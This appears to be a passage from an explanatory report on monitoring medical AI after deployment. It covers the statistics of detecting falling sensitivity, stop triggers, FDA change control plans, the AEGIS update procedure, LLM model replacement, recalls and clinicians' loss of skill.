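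These quantities reveal some faults quickly and others hardly at all. In a hospital where 2% of patients have pneumonia, the invented system flags 116 of every 1,000 films, 18 of them correctly. If its specificity fell to 80%, it would flag 214, and staff would probably notice within days. If its sensitivity fell to 80%, it would flag 114. Nobody would notice that change, so the hospital has to count missed cases to detect it.

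### How many confirmed cases it takes

Suppose the hospital collects *n* patients with confirmed pneumonia and counts how many the system missed. If the true miss rate is *q*, the chance of at least *k* misses is

Σ [ n! ÷ (j! × (n − j)!) ] × qʲ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n.

At 90% sensitivity *q* is 0.1, and at 80% it is 0.2. The hospital chooses a value of *k* that the unchanged system would reach less than 5% of the time:

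| Confirmed cases | Expected misses at 90% | Expected misses at 80% | Investigate from | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 4 | 5 misses | 4% | 37% |
| 50 | 5 | 10 | 10 misses | 2% | 56% |
| 70 | 7 | 14 | 12 misses | 4% | 77% |
| 100 | 10 | 20 | 16 misses | 4% | 87% |

With 20 cases, the hospital would probably miss the fall. With 100, it would have a good chance of detecting the fall, but collecting that many cases would take five months if it X-rays 1,000 such patients a month. In that time, the weaker system would miss about ten more people than the old one would have. The calculation also assumes that the original 90% was exact. A hospital that estimated it from a small validation study would need even more cases.

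To count the software's misses, a hospital also needs diagnoses for the patients the software didn't flag. In the invented system's intended use, a radiologist reads every film within a day. These readings supply most of those diagnoses without extra work, as long as the radiologist doesn't see the software's output first. A hospital that dropped them to save time would lose its main check on the software.

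Checking a sample works better for common errors than for rare ones. *Beyond Time Saved* suggests that clinicians write their own brief version of about 1 in 20 AI-written notes before reading the AI's version. Missed pneumonias are too rare for sampling, since checking 1 in 20 unflagged films would find one about every ten months.

### Who can stop it

Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* recommends naming one person who is responsible for monitoring and who reports regularly to the clinical director. In an example in *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (2025), about software that predicts length of stay, named clinicians had the authority to stop the tool if it behaved abnormally. That authority is most useful if the hospital has agreed on the triggers beforehand. For the pneumonia system,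 they might be:

- Results attached to the wrong patient, or a software version that nobody announced: stop at once.
- A flag rate or a share of unusable images well outside its usual range: find the cause within a day, and stop if nobody can.
- Sixteen or more misses in 100 confirmed cases: the responsible clinician reviews the missed films and decides whether to pause.

The last trigger calls for judgment because an unchanged system would set it off in about one of every 25 blocks of 100 cases, and stopping a good system also harms patients.

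Monitoring takes staff time, and Paragon Institute (2025) argues that hospitals will not do it if it is too burdensome. It recommends AI-specific monitoring only where a device's output is unpredictable and an error could cause meaningful harm. Focusing on harm is sensible, but unpredictability is a weaker criterion because a system that always gives the same output for the same film can still become less accurate when the films it receives change.

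### Updates approved in advance

Most AI devices are locked after authorization, meaning they do not learn from new patients. Farhad Abtahi of the Karolinska Institute in Sweden told Newsbeast, a Greek news site, that every improvement therefore requires retraining and validation. If every improvement also required a new FDA submission, makers might not update a model that was getting worse.

The FDA issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans in August 2025. In such a plan, the system's maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission for each.

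A plan for the pneumonia system might allow the maker to retrain it on films from new X-ray machines if sensitivity and specificity on a fixed set of films do not fall by more than two percentage points. The maker could not extend the system to children under this plan. The hospital still has to check whether each new version works on its own patients, which it can do by keeping a set of its own films with confirmed diagnoses and testing the version on them.

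The EU's AI Act also allows changes that the maker has described in advance, but *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is still unclear when a change is substantial enough to require a new assessment. The paper also notes that neither set of rules specifies which measurements should trigger an update or how much decline in performance is acceptable.

### AEGIS

AEGIS, which Abtahi and his colleagues developed at Karolinska and published in *npj Digital Medicine* on 13 October 2026, is an attempt to turn these rules into a procedure. It supports the maker's decisions and has no power to approve a device. Each time the maker retrains a model, AEGIS tests the new version on a fixed set of patients that never enters the training data, and issues one of four decisions:

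- **Reject** if performance is below a safety floor.
- **Clinical review** if it is close to the floor, or clearly worse than that of the first approved version.
- **Conditional approval**, with closer monitoring, if the incoming data have shifted moderately or there are concerns about fairness or explainability.
- **Approve** if none of these applies.

A separate alarm goes off if the version already in use does badly on the newest patients or if their data look very different. The two outputs are independent because a failing model may or may not have a good replacement.

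The March preprint describes a test on the records of 20,336 intensive care patients, 4,067 of whom formed the fixed set. The minimum sensitivity required for detecting sepsis was 65%. Afdideh and colleagues corrupted some of the later data to trigger each decision.

| Version | New data | Sensitivity | Decision | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | Same hospital | 72% to 75% | Approve | No |
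| 6 | Half from another hospital | 80.9% | Conditional approval | No |
| 7 | Same hospital | 70.2% | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 100 heavily distorted records | 69.7% | Approve | Yes |
| 9 | Same hospital | 82.4% | Approve | No |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records, many with false labels | 42.8% | Reject | Yes |

The approval of version 8 doesn't match the stated rules, which call for clinical review when sensitivity falls more than 1.5 points below the first version's 72.3%. Version 7 was 2.1 points below and went to review, but version 8 was 2.6 points below and was approved. The drift rules also don't cover a shift in 80% of the monitored inputs, because conditional approval applies to shifts in 30% to 70% of them and the alarm to shifts in more than 90%.

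The tolerance of 1.5 points is also very small. If sepsis was as common in the fixed set as in the first training data (8.8%), the set contained about 360 cases, and 1.5 points is five or six patients. Afdideh and colleagues consider simple thresholds adequate because the set is large, but only patients with sepsis count towards sensitivity. Version 10's AUC was 0.912, only slightly below the first version's 0.922, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the collapse in sensitivity.

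A second test used real differences between patients. The model outlined brain tumours on scans, and its score measured the overlap with experts' outlines, from 0 to 1. The fixed set came from patients who had already been treated. As the researchers added scans from before surgery to the training data, the model improved on the incoming scans, where its score rose as high as 0.931, but eventually got worse on the fixed set, where its score peaked at 0.742 and then fell to 0.698. AEGIS rejected the last five versions because they were worse than the version in use, although all of them were above the minimum of 0.676.

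Both tests replayed old data, and the sepsis model used each patient's whole stay in intensive care, so it was not predicting in advance. The tests show how the procedure behaves, but no hospital has yet shown that it protects patients.

### When the provider replaces the model

Nearly a third of US hospitals have integrated generative AI into their health records, according to *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026). Many of these tools depend on an LLM from another company, and that company may replace the model every few months. If a hospital needs five months to collect 100 confirmed cases, the model it is checking could be replaced before it finishes.

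It is better to test the replacement before the switch, on stored cases that have never been public. Suppose the old model gets 180 of 200 cases right and the new one 168. If only the totals are compared, the drop from 90% to 84% could easily be due to chance. But if the new model corrected 4 of the old one's errors and made 16 new ones, a split that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time between equally good models. Comparing answers case by case therefore detects smaller changes, and doctors can read the 16 new errors to see whether any involve a dangerous disease. Each case needs several runs because an LLM's answers vary.

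The hospital also needs a contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of changes. If the LLM's provider has withdrawn the old version, the hospital may be unable to return to it, so it has to be prepared to provide care without the tool. A predetermined change control plan is poorly suited to this situation because the device maker can specify its own tests in advance but can't specify what the provider will change.

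A system can become outdated even if its LLM is frozen. *HepDecide* describes a prototype for liver disease that bases its advice on a stored index of guidelines. If a medical society revises its guidance and nobody rebuilds the index, the tool will keep citing the old recommendations as if they were current.

The American Medical Association's non-binding framework for AI agents, released on 13 October 2026, calls for clinical authority to be "maintained through demonstrated performance" (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*). By that standard, clinical authority would have to be established again for a new model.

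### What hospitals do in practice

Only 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, and most of those had no continuous drift detection. The federal survey's higher figure of 79% covers only hospitals that use predictive AI. Since 71% of hospitals do, it corresponds to about 56% of all hospitals, so the two figures may describe much the same situation.

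Clinicians seem to have little part in this monitoring. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarizes a review of 12 deployment studies. Nearly all had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing oversight by clinicians. A hospital can have a monitoring committee that a paper never mentions, so Yesil goes too far in concluding that oversight vanishes once the software goes live. Still, other reviews describe similar gaps. Evans (2026) notes that the many guidelines and frameworks for developing and evaluating data-driven decision support have limitations in how they cover the involvement of health professionals. In *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, only 2 of 11 studies had planned structured monitoring of harms, and none reported how often clinicians overrode the AI.

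Britain may soon require more monitoring of medical AI after deployment. In October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations of a report on the approval of medical AI and promised a full implementation plan by spring 2027, according to *Reino Unido vai monitorar dispositivos médicos baseados em IA* (2026). The regulator's next test programme will focus on monitoring devices in use. Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, expects monitoring requirements to benefit patients only if somebody enforces and funds them.

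### Incident reports and recalls

Incident reports are a poor way to detect drift. Afdideh and colleagues cite an analysis by Babic and colleagues of the FDA's database, which contained 943 adverse events for 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023. Drift does not count as an adverse event, so nobody can report it there. Reports of single missed pneumonias don't reveal it either, because each miss looks ordinary even if the miss rate has doubled. Only someone who counts all the misses will notice the change.

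Recalls usually follow obvious faults. Lee and colleagues (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, followed by software that stopped working or responded late. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, which suggests many faults were there from the start. The low number of recalled devices is therefore weak evidence that the others have kept their accuracy.

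### Loss of skill

Monitoring only the software does not show whether doctors are becoming worse at catching its errors. Suppose an AI system misses 10 of 100 pneumonia cases, and doctors at first find 5 of those themselves. If they get out of practice and find only 3, the number of patients whose pneumonia is overlooked rises from 5 to 7, while the system's sensitivity stays at 90%.

Warnings about this are more common than measurements. The best-known measurement is the Polish colonoscopy study mentioned earlier, by Budzyń and colleagues (*Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). It found a drop of 6 percentage points in adenoma detection (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Chance is an unlikely explanation, but the study had no control group, so other explanations remain possible.

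A hospital can measure how well its doctors read without the AI by testing them once a year on a set of stored films. The set should contain many more pneumonia cases than doctors see in a normal day, or the result will be too imprecise to use. Regular unaided reading would also give them practice, though how much they need is unknown. Doctors who trained with the AI from the beginning are harder to assess because they have no earlier score, so the hospital would have to compare them with older colleagues. It will depend on these doctors' unaided reading whenever it has to switch the system off.
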